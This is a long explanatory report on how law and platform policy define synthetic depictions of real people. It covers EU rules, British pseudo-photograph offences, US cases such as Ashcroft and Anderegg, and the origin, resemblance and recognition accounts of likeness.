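# How law and platform policy define synthetic depictions of real people

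## What a definition of a synthetic depiction has to settle

A synthetic depiction is an image, video or audio clip that software has wholly or partly produced and that shows or seems to show a person. Most people call the realistic ones deepfakes, after the username of a Redditor who posted face-swapped pornography of celebrities in November 2017. Legislators and companies have since written many rules for such material, including criminal offences, rights to sue, labelling requirements and grounds for removing posts. These rules define the material differently, and each applies only to what its definition covers.

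### One picture, five questions

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a politician under arrest and gets a picture of a woman in handcuffs on the steps of a town hall. She resembles the mayor of a mid-sized town. Whether any rule applies to the picture depends on whether it depicts a real person, whether anyone can recognise her, how realistic it looks, how much of it software made, and what it shows.

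Most rules don't apply to a face that belongs to no real person, because nobody has been wronged, but some still do. The European Union's transparency rules for "deep fakes", for example, also cover existing places and events, so they could apply to an invented mayor shown at a real town hall.

Recognition is a separate matter, since a face can belong to a real person whom no viewer recognizes. The mayor's constituents would know her at a glance, but people two counties away would need a caption naming her. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whose recognition counts and whether it can depend on a caption.

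If a realistic depiction of a politician being arrested were redrawn as a newspaper cartoon, her constituents would still recognize her, but none of them would think the police had arrested her. A rule against deception would no longer apply, though a rule against using her face to sell things still might.

Now suppose that a photographer really did catch the mayor on those steps, and software added only the handcuffs. Nearly all of the picture is authentic, but the small synthetic part is what makes it false. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of forty social media platforms, found that only nine define AI-generated content or related terms, and platforms' definitions disagree about such cases. The altered photograph meets TikTok's definition, which covers anything that machine learning has "generated or modified". It does not meet the definition used by Pixiv, an art-sharing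 site, which reserves "AI-generated" for work in which AI carries out "all or most of the production process".

The rules that apply to a synthetic picture of a real person depend on what it shows. A picture of a mayor being arrested raises issues of election law and labelling duties. If the picture shows her holding a branded drink instead, the issue is her right to control commercial use of her face. If it shows her naked, making or sharing it is a crime in a growing number of countries.

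One recent law answers all five questions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate intimate material of people without their consent, and its preamble explains the limits. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable real people. A depiction is realistic if the face, voice or body appears "in a credible real-life manner, regardless of the realism of the context". A lifelike body on the surface of the moon would therefore count, but a cartoonish or physically impossible one would not. The ban does not cover changes to the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture, but it does cover any edit that exposes more of the body. The material must show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so the image of the mayor in handcuffs, fully dressed, is excluded for that reason alone. The preamble also relies on these limits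 to justify the ban's interference with freedom of expression, so a legislator who loosened one of them would have to justify the ban again.

### Which viewer decides

Recognition and realism both depend on how viewers perceive a depiction, and legislators and courts often settle them with a reasonable-person test. A judge or jury decides how an ordinary viewer, fairly attentive and without special training, would take the depiction. Neither the maker's knowledge that the picture is fake nor a forensic analyst's ability to find traces of software settles the matter. A test based on the maker's intention would excuse anyone who could plausibly claim to have been joking, and one based on expert analysis would excuse nearly every fake that a laboratory could detect.

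Legal tests can ask a reasonable viewer to judge either authenticity or identity. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American federal law on intimate images, the reasonable person judges whether a depiction could pass for a genuine picture. In disputes over look-alikes, the reasonable viewer judges identity. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes a case that Nespresso took to Israel's Supreme Court after a competitor's commercial cast an actor resembling George Clooney, who advertised Nespresso. The court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the commercial was intended to ridicule rather than imitate. This reasoning makes the advertiser's purpose part of the viewer's judgment, which suggests that the test leaves a lot of discretion to whoever applies it. From this and similar cases, the paper concludes that a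 likeness is defined by a consensus of viewers rather than by any single objective trait.

The test also depends on what the public is used to seeing. An ordinary viewer in 1994 had little reason to doubt a photograph, but one in December 2026 has seen many fakes and may well doubt a genuine photograph. It is unclear whether this change brings more or fewer synthetic depictions within the same statutory wording.

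Outside a courtroom, people who sort thousands of posts tend to merge the question of whether a post depicts someone real with the question of whether it looks real. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of how platforms label content under EU law, researchers needed to judge whether posts resembled existing people or things. Comparing each post with a specific real subject proved difficult, so they judged whether its style realistically imitated a genuine recording. A lifelike picture of a person who doesn't exist passes that test.

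### Three routes to a likeness

A model can produce a real person's face from a name in the prompt, from photographs the user supplies, or by editing an existing picture. Bariach and colleagues distinguish these routes by the point at which information about the person enters the process. They call a model "indexically sufficient" for someone when its training alone lets it depict that person.

Typing a person's name into an image model produces their likeness only if the model has learned their face, and often it has not. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image models on the names of 1,269 public figures, using face-recognition software to compare the results with real photographs. Famous names tended to produce the right face, while unfamiliar ones usually produced an invented face that suited the name. Two of the models produced a recognisable likeness of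 the actress Casey Wilson, and the other two produced a generic stranger. A user who types a private citizen's name may therefore intend to depict that person and get an invented face. A definition based on the user's purpose would cover that image, but one based on resemblance would not.

A prompt that names no one can also produce a real person's likeness. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) documents prompts for mundane products such as T-shirts that led an older model to reproduce real people from its training pictures. A user could easily assume that the model had invented the person. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested fourteen models and found that descriptions without names still produced recognisable subjects, though celebrities appeared less often than fictional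 characters or logos. They used an automated judge to identify the subjects, and it agreed with human labels only about two-thirds of the time on a separate test set, so the general finding is more reliable than any exact rate.

When users supply the photographs, a model can learn a neighbour's face as readily as an actor's. Likeness rights that developed around the market value of celebrities fit these cases poorly. So do offences defined in terms of "altering" a photograph, because the software learns from the supplied pictures and produces a new one without changing them.

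Editing raises the opposite difficulty. The person's identity is clear because the face comes straight from the original photograph, even if the model has learned nothing about them. It is unclear whether a mostly authentic picture counts as "generated", and whether an untouched face can be a synthetic likeness.

### What each family of rules protects

Much of the disagreement between definitions makes sense once one looks at whom a rule protects.

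Child-image offences protect children in general, including those nobody can identify and, in some countries, those who do not exist. British law has covered computer-made images since 1994, under the term "pseudo-photograph". One reason for such broad coverage, given in the European Union's regulation, is that even wholly synthetic material risks normalising abuse. On that reasoning, the first two questions matter much less.

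Intimate-image offences protect the person depicted, so the image must show a real person. The same regulation describes such material as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". Whether the material is lawful usually depends on consent, and some legislatures now punish more than publication. According to Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, South Korea extended its offence in September 2024 to possessing and viewing sexually explicit deepfakes.

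In 1858 a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed, which shows that a likeness need not look like a photograph. Two legal traditions grew from such disputes. Many European countries recognise a right to one's own image, based on dignity and privacy, while about half of the American states recognise a right of publicity, based on the commercial value of fame. *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) compares the two as protection against deepfakes. Both guard against others appropriating a person's identity, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 expressly extends the right of publicity to the voice in the AI context.

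Data protection law covers information relating to an identifiable living person. A false picture of a mayor is still information about the mayor, however crude it looks, so whether the law applies depends little on how realistic the picture is. The law also covers the photographs that a user feeds into a model.

Transparency and election rules protect the audience. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires those who use AI to make a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificial. Election laws often add a time limit. According to an overview in the National Law Review, the Texas law covers deepfake videos in the 30 days before an election, and related provisions have faced constitutional challenges. An honest label can remedy the deception these rules address, but it does not help someone shown nude in a synthetic image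 without their consent.

Platform policies are private terms of use that apply alongside all of these. They mix the aims and can bar material that no statute covers. Patreon's definition of a deepfake, for instance, extends beyond people to any manipulated event or scene that "is not real or did not occur".

### From 1994 to December 2026

- 1994: the British Parliament adds "pseudo-photograph" to the Protection of Children Act 1978.
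- 1996: the US Congress extends federal child-pornography law to computer-made images.
- 2019: Texas passes its election deepfake law, and Virginia makes sharing fabricated intimate images a crime.
- 2023: China's rules on "deep synthesis" take effect.
- May 2025: the TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law in the United States.
- 20 February 2026: Indian rules begin to require platforms to label "synthetically generated information" and embed permanent provenance markers in it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes.
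- 2 August 2026: the AI Act's transparency duties start to apply, two weeks after the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: the EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material starts to apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, generators already on the market before August must also mark their output in machine-readable form by this date.

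Abbas and colleagues counted 11 new laws and policies on harmful online information worldwide in 2016 and 71 in 2025. They also found a shift from broad bans on "false information" towards rules on specific harms such as deepfakes and intimate images. Their count excludes state and provincial law, so it misses the state laws that make up much of US deepfake law.

### What researchers mean by "deepfake"

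Legislators would find it difficult to borrow a ready definition from scholars. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, took the thousand papers that Google Scholar ranked most relevant, kept 826 peer-reviewed ones in English, and used a language model to extract and classify the definitions. They found a stated or implied definition in 659 papers. The other 167 discussed deepfakes without making clear what they were.

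The review coded the definitions on three dimensions, and one paper could fall under several headings:

| Dimension | Category | Share of the 659 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity source | One person's identity transferred to another | 95.3% |
| | A real person's features altered | 9.1% |
| | A person invented outright | 5.9% |
| Intent | Deceptive | 94.7% |
| | Non-deceptive | 16.7% |
| Extent of change | Whole identity or scene | 78.8% |
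| | Selected features | 29.3% |

Scholars agree on the central case, a deceptive swap of a whole identity, which 470 papers describe. They disagree about invented people, small edits and uses that don't deceive, and drafters of legal definitions most need guidance on the first two. The coding also has no category for how real the result looks or whether anyone can recognise the person.

The 95.3% agreement figure is probably too high. Liu and colleagues found 120 papers where the language model's classification conflicted with its own reasoning, and they corrected those classifications by hand. But their published list still puts a 2019 paper on machine-written text comments, and another on AI-generated faces, under transfer from one identity to another.

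Lawmakers have moved furthest from scholars on the question of intent. Fernandez's 2021 survey, *Deep fakes*, found a consensus on two elements, the use of AI and the creator's intent, but also found that deepfakes are hard to separate from simpler edits in practice. The AI Act's definition includes the use of AI but not intent, and depends on how the content would appear to a person.

Liu and colleagues want regulators to base the rules on where the depicted identity comes from. Swaps might need consent from both people, alterations might need consent from the one person shown, and depictions of wholly invented people might need only minimal restriction. British legislators had taken the opposite approach to one kind of picture three decades earlier.

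## Images that look like photographs: the pseudo-photograph laws

In 1994 the British Parliament made an indecent picture of an invented child punishable in the same way as a photograph of a real one, as long as the picture looked like a photograph. Prosecutors now apply that law to the output of image generators. The US Congress adopted very similar wording in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2002 because American free-speech law gives far more weight to whether a real child was harmed in making the picture.

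### Appearance instead of origin

The *Protection of Children Act 1978* was written when photographs were physical objects. By the early 1990s police officers and child-safety campaigners feared that it would not cover digital images, and Parliament amended it through the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994*. The amendment treated computer data as a photograph if it could be converted into one, and added "to make" to the existing offence of taking an indecent photograph. It also introduced the category of pseudo-photograph, which section 7(7) of the amended Act defines as an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that "appears to be a photograph".

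The method is irrelevant under this wording. A painter skilled enough to make a picture look like a photograph could make a pseudo-photograph, and so could someone typing a prompt into an image generator. The person shown does not have to exist.

Section 7(8) treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child. The same applies if the "predominant impression" is of a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. In 1994 a child meant someone under 16. Parliament raised the age to 18 with effect from May 2004.

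An invented person has no date of birth, so impression is the only possible evidence of age. On the usual reading, an authentic photograph of a woman of 19 who looks 16 is not a photograph of a child, and her birth certificate would prove it, but the law treats a generated picture that gives the same impression as showing a child, and no document could rebut that. The jury decides the question of age. According to *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, courts do not admit expert evidence on age because jurors don't need it.

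A definition based on appearance is also easy for non-lawyers to use. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), written for teachers and others who work with children, tells them that it is not their job to work out whether software made an image and that they should report it either way.

### Two photographs and some tape

In March 2000, the High Court considered the limits of the phrase "appears to be a photograph" in two appeals that it heard together. One of them, Goodland's, concerned two pieces of photographs that he had taped together, one hinged over the other. *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*, a note on the case by the law firm Swan Turton, contrasts this with the usual pseudo-photograph, in which parts of different pictures are joined by computer. The court held that the taped item was not a pseudo-photograph.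 Although it was made from photographs, it did not appear to be one, because anyone could see that two pieces had been taped together.

The holding shows that the courts apply the test literally. Neither Goodland's purpose in taping the pieces together nor the photographic origin of each piece mattered. A clean scan of the same item would have been a harder case, since a viewer might mistake it for a single photograph.

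The other appeal, by a man named Atkins, depended on what it means to "make" an image. Atkins's computer had stored copies without his intending it. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), Lord Justice Simon Brown held that making includes deliberate copying but not unintentional copying. He reasoned that otherwise the prosecution could prove the more serious offence of making on the same facts as possession.

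### Tracings, cartoons and the second British offence

An appearance test does not cover an image made by tracing an indecent photograph or filtering it until it looks like a sketch. Parliament closed this gap in July 2008 by adding section 7(4A) to the 1978 Act. References to a photograph now include "a tracing or other image" that is not itself a photograph or pseudo-photograph but derives from the whole or part of one, or from a combination of them.

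Unlike the 1994 definition, section 7(4A) depends on where an image came from, not how it looks. It may also reverse the result in Goodland's appeal. An item that combines parts of two photographs without appearing to be a photograph itself is close to what the 2008 wording describes, although a defendant could argue that taping photographs together does not derive a new image from them.

Parliament dealt separately with drawings and computer graphics not based on any photograph. The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. Section 65 excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs from the meaning of "image", so that the two regimes do not overlap. It also provides that an image of a child includes "an image of an imaginary child". According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the offence is aimed at computer-generated images, cartoons,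 manga and drawings.

A photograph or pseudo-photograph need only be indecent, a low threshold in English law, while a prohibited image must be pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The 1978 Act covers making, distributing and possessing with a view to distribution, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Simple possession falls under a separate 1988 Act, with a maximum of five years. The 2009 offence covers only possession. Anyone convicted over a pseudo-photograph goes on the sex offenders' register automatically, while an adult convicted over a prohibited image is registered only if sentenced to two years or more.

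Prosecutors therefore have to decide which category an image falls into, and the guidance advises them to consider whether it would look like a photograph if printed. If it would, they should charge it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph. High-quality AI images can pass this test. The guidance also notes that software can make a real photograph look AI-generated. These laws still cover such an image, because it either still looks like a photograph or counts as an image derived from one.

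### The Nelson case

The case of Hugh Nelson, whom Greater Manchester Police first arrested in June 2023, shows why the 2008 amendment matters. Nelson had used AI software to alter photographs of real children. According to the College of Policing's account of the investigation, *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, his images looked like cartoons and did not meet the prosecutors' test for pseudo-photographs.

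On appearance alone, Nelson's images belonged with the prohibited images. But the Crown Prosecution Service says that he admitted four counts of distributing indecent photographs of children and one of publishing an obscene article. The most likely explanation is section 7(4A), under which the images he derived from photographs of real children count as photographs, however cartoonish they look. If he had produced identical pictures from a written prompt, the 1978 Act would probably not have applied. In that case, prosecutors would have had the 2009 offence for possession and older obscenity law for distribution.

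In October 2024 a judge sentenced Nelson to 18 years in prison and a further six on extended licence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*. The sentence is weak evidence of how seriously English courts treat synthetic images, because the 16 charges included encouraging others to rape children.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a tool for making child sexual abuse images. The offence covers tools for making both pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, which need not look like photographs, so it is no defence that a generator only produces cartoons. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years.

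### Gillespie's case for starting again

The categories have grown piecemeal since 1978. In *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, Gillespie (2026), a legal scholar at Lancaster University, thinks that prosecutors and judges now confuse them. He largely accepts the current definition of a pseudo-photograph, and describes the category as best suited to manipulated photographs, such as two spliced together. Parliament also meant it to cover fully computer-generated images, but until recently most of those still looked like drawings or renderings. He thinks recent deepfakes "probably do meet the standard".

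He objects to how the law treats images once they fall within a category. When Parliament added "to make" in 1994, some lawyers assumed that the verb applied only to pseudo-photographs, since a person takes a photograph but makes a fake one. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *R v Bowden*, holding that Bowden had made photographs by downloading existing images, because doing so created new files on his computer. In 2002 the same court extended the reasoning to a man who opened an email attachment. As a result, "to make" covers both creating a new abuse image and viewing an existing one.

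Gillespie illustrates the problem with two imaginary men. Karl downloads an image from a website, and Lee asks someone to post him a print of the same image. Both have done the same thing, but Karl is guilty of making the image and Lee only of possessing it. Lee, unlike Karl, could argue that he had a legitimate reason to have it, or that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. Sentencing guidelines reduce the difference by treating downloading as possession, but Karl still has neither defence.

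The second confusion is between child-abuse images and the newer offences that protect adults from intimate-image abuse. Gillespie relies on *R v Hargrave* (2025), in which a police officer had secretly filmed a child at home. Prosecutors could have charged him with taking indecent photographs of a child, but instead charged him with voyeurism, which has a two-year maximum sentence, and with "making" such photographs by storing the files. Everyone then treated voyeurism as the main offence, and he received a suspended sentence of 13 months. When the Solicitor General challenged the sentence as too lenient, the Court of Appeal thought treating the case as one of production would have made no difference.

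Gillespie would replace the present offences with three, covering access to an image, its distribution and its production. Production would mean creating an original image, including a pseudo-photograph, while copying or viewing would count as access. This would suit generated images well, because prompting a model to create a new picture would clearly be production, and looking at it later would not. *Hargrave* is weak support for the proposal because the footage was authentic, the child's age was known, and prosecutors overlooked the right charge under existing law. Gillespie concedes that they might still have charged voyeurism if the offences had been simpler, and he also recommends better guidance on choosing charges.

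### The American attempt of 1996

Until 1996, US federal law defined child pornography as images made with actual minors. The Child Pornography Prevention Act then extended the definition to any picture, including a "computer-generated image or picture", that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Like the British definition, this wording was based on appearance and did not require a real child.

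In Britain an Act of Parliament settled the matter. In the United States any such law had to comply with the First Amendment, which protects sexual material unless it falls into an exception such as obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) recognised a separate exception for child pornography, whether or not it is obscene. The Supreme Court reasoned mainly that the material was a permanent record of the abuse of the children pictured, that its circulation hurt them further, and that its sale gave people a financial motive to abuse more children.

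A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the 1996 wording, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck it down. The statute did not follow the *Miller* test, so the government could not defend it as a ban on obscenity. The government could not rely on *Ferber* either, because images made without any child recorded no crime and had no victims in their production. The court also worried that "appears to be" might cover too much, including mainstream films in which young-looking adults play teenagers.

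The government had other arguments, and the court rejected each of them:

| Government's argument | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use synthetic images to seduce children | The state can't ban speech fit for adults because it might reach children |
| The images whet the appetites of paedophiles | The link between the images and later abuse was remote, and a tendency to encourage crime is not enough |
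| Banning them would help to eliminate the market in real abuse images | If synthetic images were good substitutes, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children |
| Prosecutors cannot tell real images from synthetic ones | The state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

The court did not rule on another clause of the 1996 Act, which covered altering innocent pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged it. The court did remark that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to those in *Ferber*. Lower courts have since relied on that remark in their rulings on morphed images.

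### "Indistinguishable", and a separate rule for obscenity

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which replaced the phrase "appears to be" in the definition. The amended definition covers a digital or computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable" from one of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The statute explains that this means virtually indistinguishable, so that an ordinary person would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor. The definition expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

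The 2003 definition is narrower than the old one because the viewer must believe that the child is real. The old wording, "appears to be", could cover a painting of a child even if the viewer did not think the child existed. The British definition falls between the two because the viewer must take the image for a photograph and the person shown for a child.

Congress also allowed defendants to avoid conviction by proving that no actual minor was used to produce the image. This defence is not available for altered pictures of an identifiable child. A realistic picture of an invented child therefore falls within the American definition, but defendants need not be convicted if they can prove that the child does not exist. This may be much easier for someone who kept the prompts than for someone who found the image online.

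For everything else, the PROTECT Act of 2003 relies on obscenity law. It added section 1466A to the federal criminal code, which covers an obscene visual depiction "of any kind" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. This includes drawings and cartoons, and the minor does not have to exist. The Act excludes drawings from the definition of child pornography but still covers them under section 1466A if they are obscene.

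Courts have upheld that arrangement. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the defendant argued that the provision could not constitutionally apply to anime images, which depicted no real child. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several Midwestern states, disagreed. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional, and that *Ashcroft* concerned a statute that was not limited to obscenity. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the conviction, stressing that the case involved "no real or real looking person".

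### *United States v. Anderegg*

Seaton was convicted of possessing images that he intended to distribute. The prosecution of Steven Anderegg in Wisconsin raised the separate constitutional question of whether the government can punish someone for simply keeping such images at home. Federal prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, and with sending such material to a child under 16. They conceded that the images depicted no actual child and that nobody could link them to one.

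Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the state's power over obscenity does not extend to private possession at home. The judge dismissed that charge and left the others in place. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed the dismissal.

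In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, the government tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. Writing for the court, Lee (2026) answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly done so too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. Lee replied that the decision was based on the privacy of the home, regardless of what the films showed.

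The government's remaining precedent was *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to punish the possession of real abuse images even at home. *Osborne* rested on protecting the children in the pictures and destroying the market for their exploitation. The government argued that it should also cover images of invented children, citing grooming, normalisation, the market in real images and the difficulty of proof. Lee found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all four justifications in 2002 and that the government had added no new evidence. He admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 decision to modern image generators, but lower courts have to follow it.

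The ruling protects only the possession at home of obscene images that involve no real child. Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor, and the court did not consider the separate definition that uses "indistinguishable". The court also ruled on the possession provision only as it applied to Anderegg and did not strike it down. This may explain why the ruling does not squarely conflict with an earlier Eighth Circuit decision, *United States v. Buie*, which refused to invalidate the same provision in all its applications.

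The ruling still stood in early December 2026. The usual 90-day period for asking the Supreme Court to review it ended on 23 November, though a request for rehearing or an extension would lengthen it. In a concurring opinion, Lee and Judge Kolar said that lower courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance if an appropriate case arose. Calvert (2026) agrees in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

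Side by side, the British and American rules treat the same images as follows:

| Image | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic picture of an invented child | Pseudo-photograph; making, sharing and possessing it are all offences | Within "indistinguishable", but the defendant can prove that no actual minor was involved; if obscene, also an offence under section 1466A, except for private possession at home in the Seventh Circuit |
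| Realistic alteration of a real child's photograph | Pseudo-photograph | Within the clause on altered pictures that *Ashcroft* left alone |
| Cartoon made from a real child's photograph | Counts as a photograph since 2008 | An offence if obscene; the clause on altered pictures may also apply |
| Drawing based on no photograph | Prohibited image; possession is an offence if it is pornographic and obscene | An offence if obscene, with the same exception for home possession in the Seventh Circuit |

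### Whether the harm needs a real child

People who think the law should require a real child argue that sexual images of children are punished more severely than other pornography because they record a crime against someone, and each new viewer adds to the injury. Without a real child, they say, the only justification left is a prediction about what the viewer might do next. American courts rarely allow the state to ban speech on such a prediction, partly because the same reasoning could justify banning violent films.

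The evidence for the prediction is thin. Lee reviewed the research and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure describes convicted offenders and cannot show that the images caused the conduct. The commission concluded in an earlier report that, for people without other risk factors, viewing such material does not appear to cause sex offences. Nearly all of this evidence predates realistic AI images, so it is a poor guide to their effects.

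The same uncertainty weakens the Supreme Court's argument about substitutes. Nobody has shown that offenders prefer a legal synthetic image to an illegal real one, though it is plausible. An offender may want both, or may value a picture because the child is real.

Supporters of the British approach point to harms beyond any done to the child in the picture. In 1996 Congress found that abusers could use computer-made images to groom children just as effectively as real ones. The Crown Prosecution Service, announcing Nelson's case, called his conduct "far from a victimless crime" and warned that it could push offenders towards abusing real children. The amount of this material has also grown. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, recorded 8,111 AI-generated images and videos, according to the National Crime Agency.

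The argument about proof has gained the most force since 2002. In *Ashcroft*, Justice O'Connor predicted that technology would soon make the ban on real images almost impossible to enforce. Justice Thomas thought the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Lee wrote in his concurrence that, according to some experts, that day may have come. Investigators lose time looking for children who don't exist, and offenders can disguise pictures of real victims as computer-generated ones. This adds to the load on an already overloaded system. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, reports that the American clearing house for such material received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023, covering both real and synthetic images.

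The Supreme Court held that "Protected speech does not become unprotected merely because it resembles [unlawful speech]." That principle is still sound, but the practical problem the Court dismissed, telling real images from synthetic ones, has become much worse. One way to deal with it is the defence in the 2003 Act, which requires the accused to prove that no real child was involved. People can keep a lawful image if they can show where it came from, but the burden of proof falls on someone who may face years in prison. Under the British rule, prosecutors don't have to prove that a real child was involved, but the rule also punishes some people whose pictures harmed nobody identifiable.

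AI has also complicated the idea of an image made without a real child. In 2002 that meant a picture that an artist or animator had drawn from imagination. Image models learn from existing pictures, and Lee cites research that found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset. If abuse images improve a generator, he suggests, demand for synthetic pictures could create demand for real ones, reviving the market concerns that decided *Osborne*. The government had not raised the point, and the record contained too little evidence for the judges to assess it.

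Even if generated images are objectionable because the generator may have learned from real victims, that is a better reason to outlaw the generator than the images. Usually nobody can connect an image it produces with any of those victims, and in Anderegg's case the government conceded that it could not. An offence of possessing or supplying the generator, like the one in Britain's 2026 Act, would address that harm without requiring a court to decide whether the child in a particular image exists.

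## Resemblance: when a generated face or voice is someone's likeness

Unlike a prosecutor using the British child-image offences, a person who claims a right over their own face or voice has to prove whom the picture or recording depicts. With photographs this was rarely difficult. In 1902 Abigail Roberson lost her case in New York's highest court against a flour company that had put her portrait on 25,000 posters. Nobody doubted that the picture was of her, but the law gave her no right over it. The public backlash led to the state's first statute on the subject a year later, according to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026). It is harder to prove whom a generated face depicts, because nobody posed for it.

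### Origin, resemblance and recognition

There are three plausible accounts of what makes a generated face or voice someone's likeness. Under the origin account, it depicts the person whose photographs, recordings or name the maker used. Under the resemblance account, it depicts anyone it looks or sounds enough like. Under the recognition account, it depicts whoever viewers or listeners take it for. An ordinary deepfake of a president fits all three, so legislators have seldom had to choose among them.

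Defining a likeness by its origin fits how people think about photographs, and it works well in contracts, where both sides know whose face is being copied. Under the 2025 agreement between the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and American advertisers, producers must give 48 hours' notice and get written consent before creating a performer's digital replica. Outside a contract, origin is hard to prove because only the maker knows which pictures were used. The definition also becomes very broad if it includes training images. Bariach and colleagues note that models trained on many people often produce average faces that blend traits from the whole training set. If everyone in that set counts, each generated face depicts millions of people.

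Resemblance is a poor guide to what a picture is *of*, although it can be checked without the maker's records and software can measure it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance is mutual but depiction is not. A portrait of a duke represents the duke, but the duke doesn't represent the portrait. Nor is a man normally a picture of his twin brother, however alike they look. Hilary Putnam later imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He argued that the ant, which has never heard of Churchill, has not drawn him.

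Recognition tracks the harm better than either, since a person suffers when others believe or imagine that they are looking at that person. Bariach and colleagues adopt a version of this test, defining a likeness as "a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person" and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it represents that person. But viewers make mistakes, and they recognise famous people far more readily than anyone else. It is also hard to prove that a picture shows a specific person, which is why French legal theorists argued more than half a century ago against any right to one's likeness.

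### Four cases that separate the accounts

| Case | Origin | Resemblance | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes a picture from one identical twin's photographs | The photographed twin | Both twins | Whichever twin the viewer knows |
| Software invents a face that happens to look like a stranger | Nobody | The stranger | The stranger, among people who know her |
| A prompt names a star, but the model returns an unknown face | The star, if using her name is enough | Not the star | Nobody |
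| Someone posts an unknown face with the star's name as a caption | Nobody, if the name played no part in making it | Not the star | The star, among viewers who don't know her face |

Suppose one twin licenses his face to an advertiser, who generates a campaign from his photographs. His brother's friends may well think that the brother has taken up modelling. On the resemblance account, the brother could veto the campaign even though it has nothing to do with him, and on the recognition account he could veto it because his friends mistook the model for him. The origin account sensibly denies him a veto, because the campaign was generated from his twin's photographs. But it would wrongly deny him one if he were a film star and the advertiser had chosen his unknown twin in order to pass the twin off as him.

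The easiest case is a failed prompt. If a model returns a generic stranger for Casey Wilson's name, as two models did in tests by Alper and colleagues, and the user posts the picture without a caption, nobody will connect it with her. It would be her likeness only under a very strict origin account, in which typing a name is enough.

A caption can attach a person's identity to an unrelated face. This case is easier for legislators to address because most publicity statutes protect names separately from likenesses. The person named can object to the use of their name without asking a court to decide whether the face is theirs.

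### How many people one face resembles

Chance look-alikes are a bigger problem than they seem. Face-matching software scores how similar two pictures are and counts them as a match if the score is above a set threshold. Its false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly counts as matches. Testers commonly use a strict setting of one false match in a million such comparisons.

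Suppose software invents a face and someone compares it with one photograph of every resident of a country of 60 million. The expected number of matches is the population multiplied by the false-match rate:

60,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 60

The invented face matches 60 real people on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it matches no one is e⁻⁶⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁶.

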